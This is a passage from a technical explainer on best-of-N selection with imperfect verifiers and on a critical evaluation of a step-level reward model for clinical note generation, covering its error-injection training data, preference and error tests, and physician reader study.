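The simplest remedy is to use a smaller N, which limits how far the verifier's mistakes can affect the choice but also makes a good candidate less likely to appear. Several newer rules control these two effects separately.

Soft best-of-N sampling picks a candidate at random, with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If three candidates score 3, 2 and 1 and λ is 1, their chances are 67%, 24% and 9%. A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N sampling, and λ = 0 makes every candidate equally likely. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with a verifier that was right about everything except the top 5% of outputs, where higher scores meant lower quality. From around 50 candidates on, soft sampling with the best λ gave about 10% higher average quality than ordinary best-of-N sampling. In a more realistic test with small trained reward models, soft sampling reached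 the same peak quality as ordinary sampling and stayed there as N grew, so its main benefit was that nobody had to stop at the right N.

The difficulty is choosing λ. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best λ, or the best N for the ordinary rule, from a sample of outputs with both verifier scores and true-quality scores. In their experiments, a larger reward model supplied the true-quality scores. For clinical notes, physicians would presumably have to supply them.

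Adding random noise to the scores has the same effect. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side, keeping the candidate with the highest noisy score is mathematically identical to soft best-of-N sampling. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) studied noise as a way to stop outsiders from working out whose preferences a verifier had learned from. In *Privacy Without Regret*, they proved that the right amount of noise also brings regret within a constant factor of the best any rule can guarantee, provided the verifier's errors are normally distributed. But the right amount depends on C and ε, which users don't know, and for typical values the guarantee applies only above about 10,000 candidates.

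Huang and colleagues designed a rule that is pessimistic about extreme scores. Ordinary best-of-N sampling can make a rare output up to N times as likely as it was before, which is how a one-in-2,000 mistake can come to dominate. Their rule puts a fixed limit on this increase. It works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Calculate a cut-off from the scores and a strictness setting β. A larger β gives a lower cut-off.
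3. Go through the candidates in order, and accept each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off.
4. Return the first one accepted.

No output can become more than roughly 1/β times as likely as before, however many candidates there are.

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules at N = 8,192 with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, as the generator. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, best-of-N sampling lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single draw, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N sampling raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%. The pessimistic rule had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. They reported results for the best β, which favors their rule. The pessimistic rule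 seems to help mainly when the verifier is poor.

Yu and colleagues apply the pessimism to each output separately, by subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual outputs. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary outputs from the generator. The network makes larger errors on outputs unlike those in its training set, so its error measures how unusual an output is. The adjusted score is the reward model's score minus λ times this error.

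The penalty was trained only on GSM8K prompts, then tested on GSM8K, the harder MATH-500 problems, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The generator was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
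| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removes most of the decline on GSM8K and a good part of it on the other benchmarks. In the last row, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked better on two of the three benchmarks than combining the reward model with the penalty. This suggests that the reward model judged those problems poorly, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the penalty helps with a bad verifier than that it improves a good one. The method also assumes that unusual outputs are suspect, so it penalizes even those that are unusual because they are exceptionally good.

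Early stopping still picks the highest-scoring candidate but limits how many are drawn. The method from Yano and colleagues needs no labels. After at least 32 candidates, it fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the other distribution has the larger spread, the method estimates the best number of candidates, n*, and stops once it has drawn that many.

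With the smallest Skywork model and a planned budget of 8,192 candidates, this saved 28% of them and left overall accuracy unchanged at 37.3%. On the subset with over-optimisation, it raised accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9%, about half the 16.3% that ordinary best-of-N sampling reached at N = 256. Late stopping is expected if n* lies beyond the best N. With another reward model, overall accuracy rose from 34.3% to 35.0%.

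The method can go wrong when incorrect answers have the higher mean score, because it then mistakes one group for the other. Incorrect answers scored higher on average in 11% of cases, but Yano and colleagues found that this would trigger a harmful early stop in only 1.4% of cases. A bigger limitation for writing tasks is that the method needs answers that fall into two groups, correct and incorrect. Draft notes for one visit differ by degrees and in several ways at once, and Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks like this to future work.

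## How was a verifier for clinical notes built, and what do its two scores mean?

Writing clinical notes is an open-ended task of this kind, and the Mayo Clinic and Illinois verifier was among the first to score such text step by step. Wang, Xu and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Clinical Note Generation*, and Wang and colleagues published the final version in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The verifier's two main scores are the same in both versions, but one of the baselines changed.

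The verifier scores only the Assessment and Plan. Wang and colleagues chose this section because it contains the clinical reasoning and takes doctors the most time. Language models already write the patient's history about as well as clinicians do, and other parts of the note, such as test results, often come straight from the medical record.

### From a good note to several bad ones

None of the visits involve real patients. For 1,205 of the 1,272 training visits, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro turned a sample medical note into a conversation, then wrote a new note from that conversation. *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes this collection, which came from an earlier project by the same group. The other 67 conversations come from ACI-BENCH, a public set of 207 visits. *ACI-BENCH* (Yim,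 Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports that medical experts wrote some of these conversations, while a doctor and a volunteer acted out the rest. The visits were originally made for marketing demonstrations.

Conversations like these may be easier to turn into notes than real ones. Wang and colleagues point out that a doctor short of time won't explain all their reasoning to the patient, so the transcript of a real visit can lack things that belong in the note.

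Gemini also wrote the gold references for training, in a format that a panel of internal medicine physicians had recommended. ACI-BENCH has its own notes, but they vary too much in style and quality to serve as a standard.

A step in a mathematical solution is usually one sentence. For clinical notes, Wang and colleagues defined five kinds of step:

- the name of each medical problem, which matters for billing as well as care
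- each sentence under a problem
- a completeness step after each problem
- a completeness step for the whole note
- an end-of-note step, which represents overall quality

A note with two problems and three sentences under each therefore has 12 steps. The completeness steps are included because a verifier that checks only what is in the note would favor short notes that leave things out.

Wang and colleagues made bad notes by introducing errors into the good ones. For each visit, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro write ten errors of each of three types, and physicians on the team inspected errors by hand. Software then swapped these errors into the gold reference at random, using each only once, and made the fourth type of error by deleting text.

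| Error type | What changes in the note | Average per bad note |
|---|---|---|
| Factual inaccuracy | A detail from the conversation becomes wrong, such as left for right or six months for one | 1.16 |
| Hallucination | The note gains a symptom, test or treatment that nobody mentioned | 1.18 |
| Unhelpfulness | A sentence becomes vague or loses important details | 1.19 |
| Incompleteness | A sentence or a whole problem disappears | 1.27 |

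The averages add up to 4.8 errors per bad note. Gemini also reworded correct sentences without changing their meaning, and the software put about 2.4 of these paraphrases into each bad note to vary the wording.

The labels follow automatically. A step with an injected error gets a minus, and a deletion gives the matching completeness step a minus. The end-of-note step also gets a minus in every bad note, whether the note has one error or eight. All other steps get a plus. The process produced 9,680 bad notes, an average of 7.6 per visit, and 10,952 training examples with the gold references included. None of the labels records a physician's choice between two notes.

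The verifier is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In training, it processed each conversation followed by a note, with a plus or minus label after every step of the note, and learned to predict the next piece of text. In a new note, a neutral placeholder takes the place of each label, and the step's score is the probability the model assigns to a plus there.

### Two tests on the same 80 visits

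Both tests use the same 80 ACI-BENCH conversations (44 acted and 36 written), so any difference between the two scores comes from the notes, not the visits. The notes come from LLaMA-Clinic, a 13-billion-parameter model that the same group had adapted to write clinical notes.

In the preference test, which Wang and colleagues call A-Prefer, the verifier chooses among three drafts by an early version of LLaMA-Clinic and is right if it picks the one a physician preferred. Three internal medicine physicians had given these preferences during the earlier project, based on correctness, format and readiness for clinical use. They reported that false or invented information was the most common problem in this first round of drafts, so the test isn't only about style.

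In the error test, or A-Verify, a later version of LLaMA-Clinic wrote the gold references, and Wang and colleagues made bad copies of them the same way as for training. The verifier is right if it scores the gold reference above every bad copy. "Gold" means only that nobody added errors on purpose. A physician who reviewed notes for 40 other visits gave less than full marks for accuracy or completeness to 31 of the notes by the finished LLaMA-Clinic and 39 of the physician-written notes.

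The table gives the results, with the number of visits out of 80 in brackets.

| What chose the note | Error test | Preference test |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier, multiplying its step scores | 98.8% (79) | 56.2% (45) |
| The same model, using only its end-of-note score | 98.8% (79) | 51.2% (41) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted to reason and then choose | 93.8% (75) | 50.0% (40) |
| An outcome reward model trained without step labels | 70.0% (56) | 37.5% (30) |

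The published version also compares the verifier with proprietary reasoning models, and Wang and colleagues report that it beat those too.

The outcome reward model in the last row was trained on the same notes with only the final label kept. Its low scores suggest that step labels help in training even if only the final score is used to choose a note.

This row is the baseline that changed. In the first preprint, the outcome reward model scored 61.3% on the error test and 51.2% on preference, and both figures came from the main verifier's own end-of-note score. The second row above shows the same preference figure for the same model, but its error test figure is 98.8% because Wang and colleagues changed how they counted a success. At first, the end-of-note score had to favor a plus for the gold reference. Later, the gold reference had to outscore its bad copies. The model had rejected 31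 of the 80 gold references, yet it ranked 79 of them first. Evidently, a verifier can rank these notes very well and still judge poorly whether a single note is acceptable.

Wang and colleagues call both tests out-of-distribution because Gemini wrote the training notes and LLaMA-Clinic wrote the test notes. The difference is fairly mild, since LLaMA-Clinic was trained partly to imitate Gemini, and the two models' notes shared more words with each other than either did with physicians' notes. The verifier also scored 98.8% on notes that Gemini wrote.

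### Putting the two scores on one scale

A random choice is right one time in three on the preference test. It is right much less often on the error test, where the odds depend on the number of bad copies per visit. If that number averages 7.6, as in training, a random choice among 8.6 notes is right about 12% of the time.

One of the weaker verifiers that Wang and colleagues trained supports this estimate. Its end-of-note score seems to contain almost no information about errors. The verifier picked the gold reference in 11.2% of visits on the error test, and in 13.8% and 10.0% on two similar tests with Gemini's notes.

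Correcting for chance widens the gap between the two scores. The verifier's score is 99% of the way from random choice to perfect on the error test and 34% of the way on the preference test.

With only 80 visits, sampling error also matters. For 79 out of 80, the textbook method (the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) gives a range of 96.3% to 101.2%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use impossible ranges like this to argue against the method for small tests. In their simulations, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50% and can't go past 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results.

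The Wilson interval is 93% to 99.8% for the error test and 45% to 67% for the preference test. The intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two scores. The verifier also predicts preference better than chance, since random choices would get 45 or more visits right less than once in 10,000 attempts.

The verifier's five-visit lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro on the preference test is much less certain. Even if the verifier got every visit right that Gemini did, plus five more, a standard test for paired results would give a p-value of 0.06. Any other pattern of overlap would give a higher one. The four-visit lead on the error test is even weaker evidence. The 15-visit lead over the outcome reward model is unlikely to be due to chance.

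The two tests also have different numbers of candidates, three in one and eight or nine in the other, but pairwise accuracy puts them on a common scale. The error test has about 609 pairs of a gold reference and a bad copy. The verifier got one visit wrong, where it misranked at least one pair and at most about eight, so its pairwise accuracy is about 99% or higher.

For the preference test, the normal model from earlier can do the conversion. If scores and quality have correlation r, the chance that the same one of three notes has both the highest score and the highest quality is

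1/3 + 3(a + b)/(4π) + 3(a² − b²)/(4π²)

where a is arcsin(r) and b is arcsin(r/2).

| Correlation (r) | Pairwise accuracy | Picks the best of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 45% |
| 0.56 | 69% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 79% |

A score of 56.2% corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of roughly 69% (95% interval: 60% to 77%). This is better than it looks, and about the same as the 66.5% that Stiennon and colleagues' reward model reached on news summaries. Even a very strong verifier, with r = 0.9, would pick the wrong note one time in five. If the normal model holds, a verifier with r = 0.56 choosing among 16 candidates would improve the chosen note by about one standard deviation. The conversion also assumes that the preferred note is the best of the three, which is doubtful when physicians disagree.

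In pairs, then, the comparison is about 99% against 69%. That gap is still large, but a verifier can score 99% without catching 99% of errors, because the average bad copy has nearly five and catching one is often enough. Suppose every bad copy had exactly five errors, and a verifier had a 72% chance of catching each one and never penalized a correct step. It would miss all five in only one copy out of 580, and would pick the gold reference in about 99% of visits. If a note had only one error, the same verifier would miss it 28% of the time. Real bad copies vary in how many errors they have, so the actual verifier probably catches more than 72% of errors, but we can't tell from the error test how many more.

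Each bad copy also contains sentences that Gemini wrote, while LLaMA-Clinic wrote the entire gold reference. The verifier might recognize some of the bad copies by the change in style.

### Do the two scores rise together?

If the error test and the preference test measured much the same ability, verifiers that did better on one should do better on the other. Wang and colleagues trained 14 versions of the verifier, so we can check this. The versions differ in which text counted towards the training penalty and which visits they learned from. Some of the training conversations were too short or unrealistic (a newborn might talk, for example), so Gemini graded each conversation as high, medium or low quality. It also graded the notes, but Wang and colleagues found those grades less accurate and ignored them.

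| Text that counted in training | Visits | Paraphrases | Error test | Preference test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, note and labels | All | No | 95.0% | 46.2% |
| Conversation, note and labels | All | Yes | 97.5% | 43.8% |
| Conversation, note and labels | High quality | No | 97.5% | 50.0% |
| Conversation, note and labels | High quality | Yes | 95.0% | 47.5% |
| Conversation, note and labels | High and medium | No | 86.2% | 45.0% |
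| Conversation, note and labels | High and medium | Yes | 98.8% | 43.8% |
| Note and labels | All | No | 91.2% | 55.0% |
| Note and labels | All | Yes | 98.8% | 56.2% |
| Note and labels | High quality | No | 87.5% | 35.0% |
| Note and labels | High quality | Yes | 93.8% | 45.0% |
| Note and labels | High and medium | No | 93.8% | 48.8% |
| Note and labels | High and medium | Yes | 96.2% | 46.2% |
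| Step markers and labels | All | No | 90.0% | 48.8% |
| Labels only | All | No | 77.5% | 37.5% |

Two of these versions each got 79 of the 80 visits right on the error test, but on the preference test one got 45 right and the other 35. The error test alone would give no reason to choose between them.

Over all 14 versions, the correlation between the two scores is 0.54. Much of that comes from the labels-only version in the last row, which did badly on both tests. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.34. Correlating the ranks instead of the scores, which limits the influence of any one version, gives 0.31. With so few versions, none of these figures is precise. The 95% interval around 0.54 runs from just above zero to 0.83, and the one around 0.34 includes zero. Sampling error in the scores also tends to lower the measured correlation, so the true correlation may be higher.

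A very poor error score seems to be a warning sign. The labels-only verifier was not trained to predict the text of a note, and Wang and colleagues take its poor results as evidence that this training matters. Among versions that score above about 90% on the error test, a difference of a few points is a weak predictor of physician preference.

Six pairs of versions in the table differ only in whether the training data included the paraphrases, so comparing them is more controlled. Adding paraphrases raised the error score in five of the six pairs, and by 4.8 percentage points on average across all six. The preference score fell in four pairs but rose by 0.4 points on average. Training on paraphrases thus made the verifier better at picking out the undamaged note but barely changed how well it predicted physicians' choices.

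Wang and colleagues report that the two scores frequently moved in different directions. They ran a reader study with physicians partly to find out which score was the better guide.

### How much of the 56.2% is luck?

The preference score also depends on the rule that turns the step scores into one number. Wang and colleagues tried nine such rules on the best verifier without changing its step scores.

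| Rule | Preference test |
|---|---|
| Product | 56.2% |
| Mean | 55.0% |
| End-of-note step only | 51.2% |
| Geometric mean | 50.0% |
| Median | 46.2% |
| Minimum | 45.0% |
| Maximum | 42.5% |
| Number of steps above 0.5 | 38.8% |
| Sum | 37.5% |

The two rules at the bottom are barely better than chance. Both favor long notes, because every extra step can add to the total but never reduce it. The product favors short notes, as the first section explained. The geometric mean is the product with this effect of length removed, and it got five fewer visits right. The ordinary mean also has no built-in preference for short notes, but it came within one visit of the product, so the geometric mean's lower score may not mean that physicians liked shorter notes.

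Wang and colleagues chose the product, the training recipe and the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) because each did best on these 80 visits. For each of the 14 versions, they reported the checkpoint with the highest preference score. Training on all the data takes about 685 updates, and the best verifier comes from update 500.

In the five other versions that also have scores from the end of training, choosing the checkpoint by preference raised the preference score by zero to five points compared with the end of training. The gain was at most 2.5 points for three of them. For the version trained on step markers and labels, this choice raised the preference score from 43.8% to 48.8% and lowered the error score from 91.2% to 90.0%. For the labels-only version, it raised the preference score from 33.8% to 37.5% and lowered the error score from 86.2% to 77.5%.

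Picking the best of 14 verifiers by their scores on an 80-visit test is also best-of-N sampling with a noisy score, so the winner's curse applies here too. The 14 preference scores average 46.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. If every verifier had a true accuracy of 46.3% and each were tested on its own set of 80 visits, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 5.6 points, and the best verifier would score about 56% on average.

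That calculation overstates the role of luck, because all the versions were tested on the same visits, and many of those visits were probably hard for all of them. If this shared difficulty accounts for half of the sampling variance, the best of 14 equally good verifiers would score about 53%. The reported verifier may well be better than the others, but on that assumption its accuracy on new visits would probably be nearer to 50% than to 56%. That is still well above the one in three expected from random choice.

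## Which notes did physicians choose when they read the verifier's selections?

In Wang and colleagues' reader study, different versions of the verifier each selected one note from 2,000 drafts of the same visit. Physicians read the selected notes without knowing their origin and said which they preferred. This comparison is much closer to real use than either of the tests.

The study used 40 ACI-BENCH visits that appear in neither the training data nor the two tests. For each visit, LLaMA-Clinic wrote drafts at 15 temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Temperature controls how random a language model's word choices are. If one word is four times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 1,024 times as likely at 0.2 and only twice as likely at 2.0. Half of the 2,000 drafts came from temperatures up to 1.0 and half from higher ones. The ten highest-scoring drafts for each visit came mostly from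 temperatures between 0.4 and 1.0, so many of the high-temperature drafts probably had little chance of being selected. Losing them would make little difference, since the expected maximum in the normal model is 3.4 for 2,000 drafts and 3.2 for 1,000.

Nine physicians took part, with at least three in each comparison, and the reported results come only from practising internal medicine physicians. For each visit, a physician read the conversation and then two uniformly formatted notes in random order. The instructions mentioned accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, but physicians ultimately had to choose the note they would rather use with a real patient, or call a tie. They could also comment on each note, which might have shown whether they rejected notes for errors or for style, but the preprint includes no analysis of any comments.

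A majority vote decided which note won each visit, which makes a preference look stronger than it is. If three physicians choose independently and each has a 60% chance of preferring note A, the majority prefers A 65% of the time. If each has a 70% chance, the majority prefers A 78% of the time. So a win rate in this study isn't the chance that a single physician would prefer the selected note.

### Three pairs of verifiers

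Wang and colleagues made three comparisons with six versions of the verifier. In the first, one version scored much higher on both tests. In the other two, the versions scored equally on one test and differently on the other.

| What differed | Higher-scoring version: preference, error | Lower-scoring version: preference, error | Whose selections physicians favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 56.2%, 98.8% | 33.8%, 86.2% | The higher-scoring version's |
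| Preference score | 55.0%, 91.2% | 43.8%, 91.2% | The higher-scoring version's |
| Error score | 45.0%, 96.2% | 45.0%, 86.2% | The higher-scoring version's |

The paper shows the win rates only in a chart, and its text gives the direction of each result without numbers. Wang and colleagues call the win in the first comparison notable. They conclude that both scores predict the quality of the selected notes, and that the preference score appears to matter more. They find this unsurprising because the preference test directly measures agreement with physicians.

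In the third comparison, physicians favored the selections of the version that was better at finding errors, which suggests that finding errors has some bearing on preference. Both versions picked the preferred note in 36 of 80 visits, but one got 77 visits right on the error test and the other 69. The result is unsurprising, because a verifier that misses errors will sometimes select a note that contains them. The harder case is two versions that do equally well on the error test but differ on preference, like the two that each got 79 of 80 visits right, which Wang and colleagues didn't compare with each other.

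### How much can three comparisons show?

Each comparison involves one pair of versions, so with enough visits it could establish that one version selects better notes than the other, but not that the difference in test scores is the reason. If the scores were unrelated to the quality of the selections, all three comparisons would still go in the expected direction one time in eight.

The versions in each pair also differ in how Wang and colleagues trained them.

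- **Both scores:** the better version learned to predict the text of the notes as well as the labels, while the other learned only the labels.
- **Preference score:** the better version again learned to predict the text of the notes, while the other learned only the step markers and labels.
- **Error score:** the better version learned from high-quality conversations with paraphrases, while the other learned from high- and medium-quality conversations without them.

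Any of these choices could affect which notes a verifier selects in ways that neither test measures. For example, one way of training might produce a verifier that gives longer notes higher scores. If the physicians liked longer notes, they would prefer that verifier's selections for their length, but their preference would appear to come from whichever test score happened to differ.

The differences in score are uncertain because they rest on few visits. The 11-point gap in preference is a difference of nine visits out of 80 (44 against 35). A standard test for paired results would give a p-value below 0.05 only if the lower-scoring version was right in at most four visits where the other was wrong. The gap in the error score is a difference of eight visits, but it is more certain. The better version got only three visits wrong, so the p-value must lie between 0.008 and 0.06. Wang and colleagues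 also chose these pairs for their scores, which tends to make the gaps look larger than they are.

The two versions in the third comparison both scored 45.0% on preference, but if their successes were independent, their true accuracies could easily differ by 15 percentage points in either direction. The margin is smaller if they tend to succeed on the same visits. Even then, this comparison, which is meant to isolate error-finding, could contain an undetected difference in preference as large as the one measured in the second comparison.

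The number of visits also limits the reader study. With 40 visits and no ties, a version would have to win 27 (68%) for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A 60% win rate would have a 95% interval from 45% to 74%. With ten ties, a version would need to win 21 of the remaining 30 visits to reach significance.

The claim that preference matters more than error-finding needs even stronger evidence, because it compares two win rates, each with its own sampling error. They would have to differ by roughly 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. It is also unclear how to compare them fairly. The gaps are about the same size, 11 points in one case and 10 in the other, but a point on the preference test doesn't measure the same thing as a point on the error test. A larger gap in the error score might have produced a larger effect.

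The preference test may have had another advantage. Three internal medicine physicians supplied its labels, and the preprint doesn't say whether any of them were also among the nine readers. If any were, the preference score partly measures how well a verifier predicts the tastes of people who later judged its selections.

### A filter before the ranking

The versions selected notes slightly differently in the reader study than in the tests. In the tests, the note with the highest product of step scores was chosen. For the reader study, Wang and colleagues took the highest-scoring note among those in which every step was more likely to deserve a plus than a minus. If no note met that condition, they took the highest-scoring one overall.

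This filter can change the choice. Suppose one note has twelve steps that all score 0.90, and another has eleven steps at 0.99 and one at 0.45. The products are 0.28 and 0.40, so the second note wins on the product alone. With the filter, the first note wins because the second has a step below 0.5. The filter may well be the better rule for medical notes, because one wrong drug can matter more than a dozen well-written sentences.

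The filter depends on whether a score is above or below 0.5, but the tests check only the order of the scores. If the filter covers the end-of-note step, it would have rejected the 31 gold references for which the best verifier rated a minus more likely than a plus at that step. A few drafts in 2,000 will probably pass anyway, but the preprint doesn't report how often each version found one. One version in a pair might have selected mostly from drafts that passed, while the other selected mostly from the whole set. The physicians' choices would then partly reflect the filter rather than the difference in test scores.

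### Comparisons the study left out

Both notes in every pair were a verifier's top choice from 2,000 drafts. The physicians never compared a selected note with a single ordinary draft, so the study can't show whether best-of-N sampling improved the notes. Both verifier versions in a pair may have selected notes worse than LLaMA-Clinic's usual output, though this is unlikely. The right baseline would be one draft generated at a low temperature, as was common in earlier clinical studies. A random draft from the 2,000 would be too easy to beat, because half of them were generated at temperatures above 1.0.

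The study also used only one value of N. If quality peaked at 50 candidates and then fell, the physicians would have seen only notes from beyond the peak, and the result would look the same. Checking this would require no new drafts, because the verifier could select from the first 16 or the first 100 of the existing 2,000, shuffled so that the temperatures stay mixed. Physicians would have to make 120 more judgements for each additional comparison if three of them each read 40 pairs.

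The study also included no physician-written notes, although an earlier study by the same group did. In *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), an early version of the group's paper on LLaMA-Clinic, two internal medicine physicians and one family physician rated notes without knowing whether a physician, LLaMA-Clinic or Gemini Pro had written them. They judged LLaMA-Clinic's notes "acceptable" or better in 90.4% of ratings, which covered accuracy, completeness and readiness for real use. Two of the three said the quality was mostly indistinguishable between the groups of notes.

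This verifier did not select LLaMA-Clinic's ordinary notes. If nine in ten of those notes are already acceptable, sampling 2,000 drafts could help only by replacing the unacceptable ones or improving on the acceptable ones. Physicians' choices between two verifiers' selections don't measure either benefit.

*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023) compared human and model writing on a larger scale. Five radiologists compared summaries of radiology reports, and five hospital physicians compared summaries of patients' questions and progress notes. Each pair had one summary by a medical expert and one by a language model. For each task, all five physicians read the same 100 pairs, which gives 500 readings, and the researchers corrected their significance tests for the number of comparisons. With 100 cases instead of 40, the margin of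 error on a 60% win rate shrinks from about 15 points to about 10.

### From three drafts to 2,000

Even if the test scores were exact, they might not apply to the reader study, because they come from choices among only three notes, or about eight or nine. On average, the highest-scoring of three drafts is at the 75th percentile of the verifier's scores, while the highest-scoring of 2,000 is at the 99.95th.

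The preference test contains only 240 drafts. If one draft in 2,000 has a flaw that earns it a very high score, the test has an 11% chance of containing any such drafts. The reader study, with 80,000 drafts, would contain about 40. A flaw can therefore have almost no effect on a verifier's preference score but decide many of its selections when it chooses from 2,000 drafts.

Very short notes are a plausible example, because multiplying the step scores favors them. Three drafts will rarely include one that leaves out half the plan, but 2,000 drafts, some written at high temperatures, will probably include several. The completeness steps have to catch all of them.

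Under the normal model, preference scores of 55.0% and 43.8%, as in the second comparison, correspond to correlations with quality of about 0.53 and 0.28. With three candidates, the first version's selections would be better by 0.2 standard deviations on average. With 2,000, the advantage would grow to 0.9, and the first version would select the better note in about three visits out of four. This prediction assumes that the correlations measured on ordinary drafts also hold for the most extreme scores. The physicians' choices favored the first version, as predicted, but they are also consistent with a much smaller advantage.

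The two tests use different kinds of candidates as well as different numbers. In the error test, the verifier has to reject copies of a good note with five injected errors. None of the 2,000 drafts was made that way. False or invented information was the main problem with the early LLaMA-Clinic drafts in the preference test. A later version may make fewer such mistakes, and selecting from 2,000 drafts should remove more of them.

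Tiny differences in score may decide the choice among the remaining drafts. A note with twelve steps at 0.999 has a product of 0.988, so it would beat a note with twelve steps at 0.998, which has a product of 0.976. A difference of a thousandth per step probably doesn't indicate which note a physician would rather use. A top-scoring note can also contain oddities. One that Wang and colleagues print, for a patient with hepatitis C, lists "Tbili" and "Total Bilirubin" as two separate normal results, although they are the same blood test.

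## Why can a verifier that finds errors fail to predict preference?

Wang and colleagues conclude that no current method predicts physicians' preferences well, and that some of what drives those preferences remains unexplored. A verifier could score 98.8% on the error test and only 56.2% on the preference test for several plausible reasons, which can all be true at once. Physicians also disagree with one another, which limits how well any verifier can score on the preference test.

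### Five errors are easier to catch than one

The error test may be too easy, because a bad copy has nearly five errors on average and the verifier often needs to detect only one. If it detects each error independently with probability q, it misses all k errors in a note with probability (1−q)^k.

| Errors in the note | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 9% | 1% |
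| 3 | 13% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.001% |

Ordinary drafts probably have few errors, which makes each bad draft harder to catch. TORTUS, a company that sells an AI scribe, reports that language models invented 1.5% of the content of its test notes and left out 3.5% of the content of the transcripts. If the first figure holds for each sentence, a plan of twelve sentences has 0.18 invented sentences on average. Wang and colleagues' bad copies have 1.18 hallucinations each, over six times as many, plus the other three types of error. (The Assessment and Plan is the hardest section to write, so the natural rate there may be higher.)

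But an easy test can't explain the whole gap. Suppose a physician reads three drafts and prefers the only one without errors, while the other two have one error each. A verifier with no false alarms picks at random among the drafts in which it notices nothing. Its chance of picking the preferred draft is

(1 + q + q²) / 3

which is 73% at q = 0.7. To bring this down to 56.2%, q would have to be about 0.47. A verifier that weak would miss all the errors in 4% of five-error copies, and with 7.6 bad copies per visit it would score only about 85% on the error test. So if physicians simply preferred the draft without errors, a verifier with a 98.8% error score should have done much better on the preference test. This argument assumes that the verifier notices the errors in ordinary drafts as readily as the injected ones.

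### Injected errors and natural ones

That assumption may be wrong, because a language model was instructed to produce the injected errors. For hallucinations, Wang and colleagues asked Gemini for new information that was "major and entirely made up". A model asked to write a good note presumably makes subtler mistakes.

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) found a similar mismatch in news summaries. It compared labelled errors in summaries by BART, a leading summarisation model at the time, with the errors in synthetic training data, and found that the two distributions differed. On one news collection, 60% of BART's errors introduced content that wasn't in the article, partly because the human-written summaries BART had learned from did the same. On another collection, only 14% of model summaries had any errors. Detectors trained on synthetic errors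 did poorly on the errors that summarisers actually made.

The best comparison for clinical notes comes from physicians who use AI scribes. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected comments that physicians in a large US hospital system had left about notes by Abridge, a commercial scribe, and grouped the 390 that related to safety by topic. The table compares five of these groups with the errors that Wang and colleagues injected.

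| What physicians complained about | Share of comments | Closest injected error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug names, doses or instructions | 18.5% | Factual inaccuracy |
| Wording, wrong pronouns, misspelled names | 15.6% | None |
| Missing parts of discussions, such as the risks of surgery | 15.1% | Incompleteness |
| Statements attributed to the wrong person | 9.5% | None |
| Disorganised text or content in the wrong section | 8.7% | None |

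About half of the comments in these five groups concern problems that Wang and colleagues didn't inject. The shares don't reliably show how common each problem is, because only 55 of 470 physicians left any comments and one of them left 151. Some of the drug errors may start in the transcription. If the software mistranscribes a drug name, the transcript and the note will match, so a verifier that compares the two won't detect the error.

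There are also reasons to think injected errors work well enough. Wang and colleagues chose three of their four error types after talking to clinical experts who had reviewed model-written notes, so the types are realistic. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024), a paper on detecting hallucinations, argues that natural examples are hard to collect in large numbers and that some synthetic ones are tricky enough to stand in for them.

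*HalluPeer* (2026) provides a direct test, though on reviews of scientific papers rather than clinical notes. Its detectors learned from errors that a language model planted in reviews. Annotators then found 20 genuine hallucinations in 1,161 real reviews. One detector caught all 20, but it had a false positive rate of 22.1%, or roughly 250 false alarms. In best-of-N sampling, a false alarm lowers the score of a good candidate, so a verifier like this one would often reject good notes for others that are no more accurate.

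*HalluPeer* is also relevant to the concern that the clinical verifier recognised Gemini's style instead of its errors. The detectors did almost as well when two other language models planted the errors. They seem to have learned something more general than one model's style, and the clinical verifier may have too.

### When the drafts are equally correct

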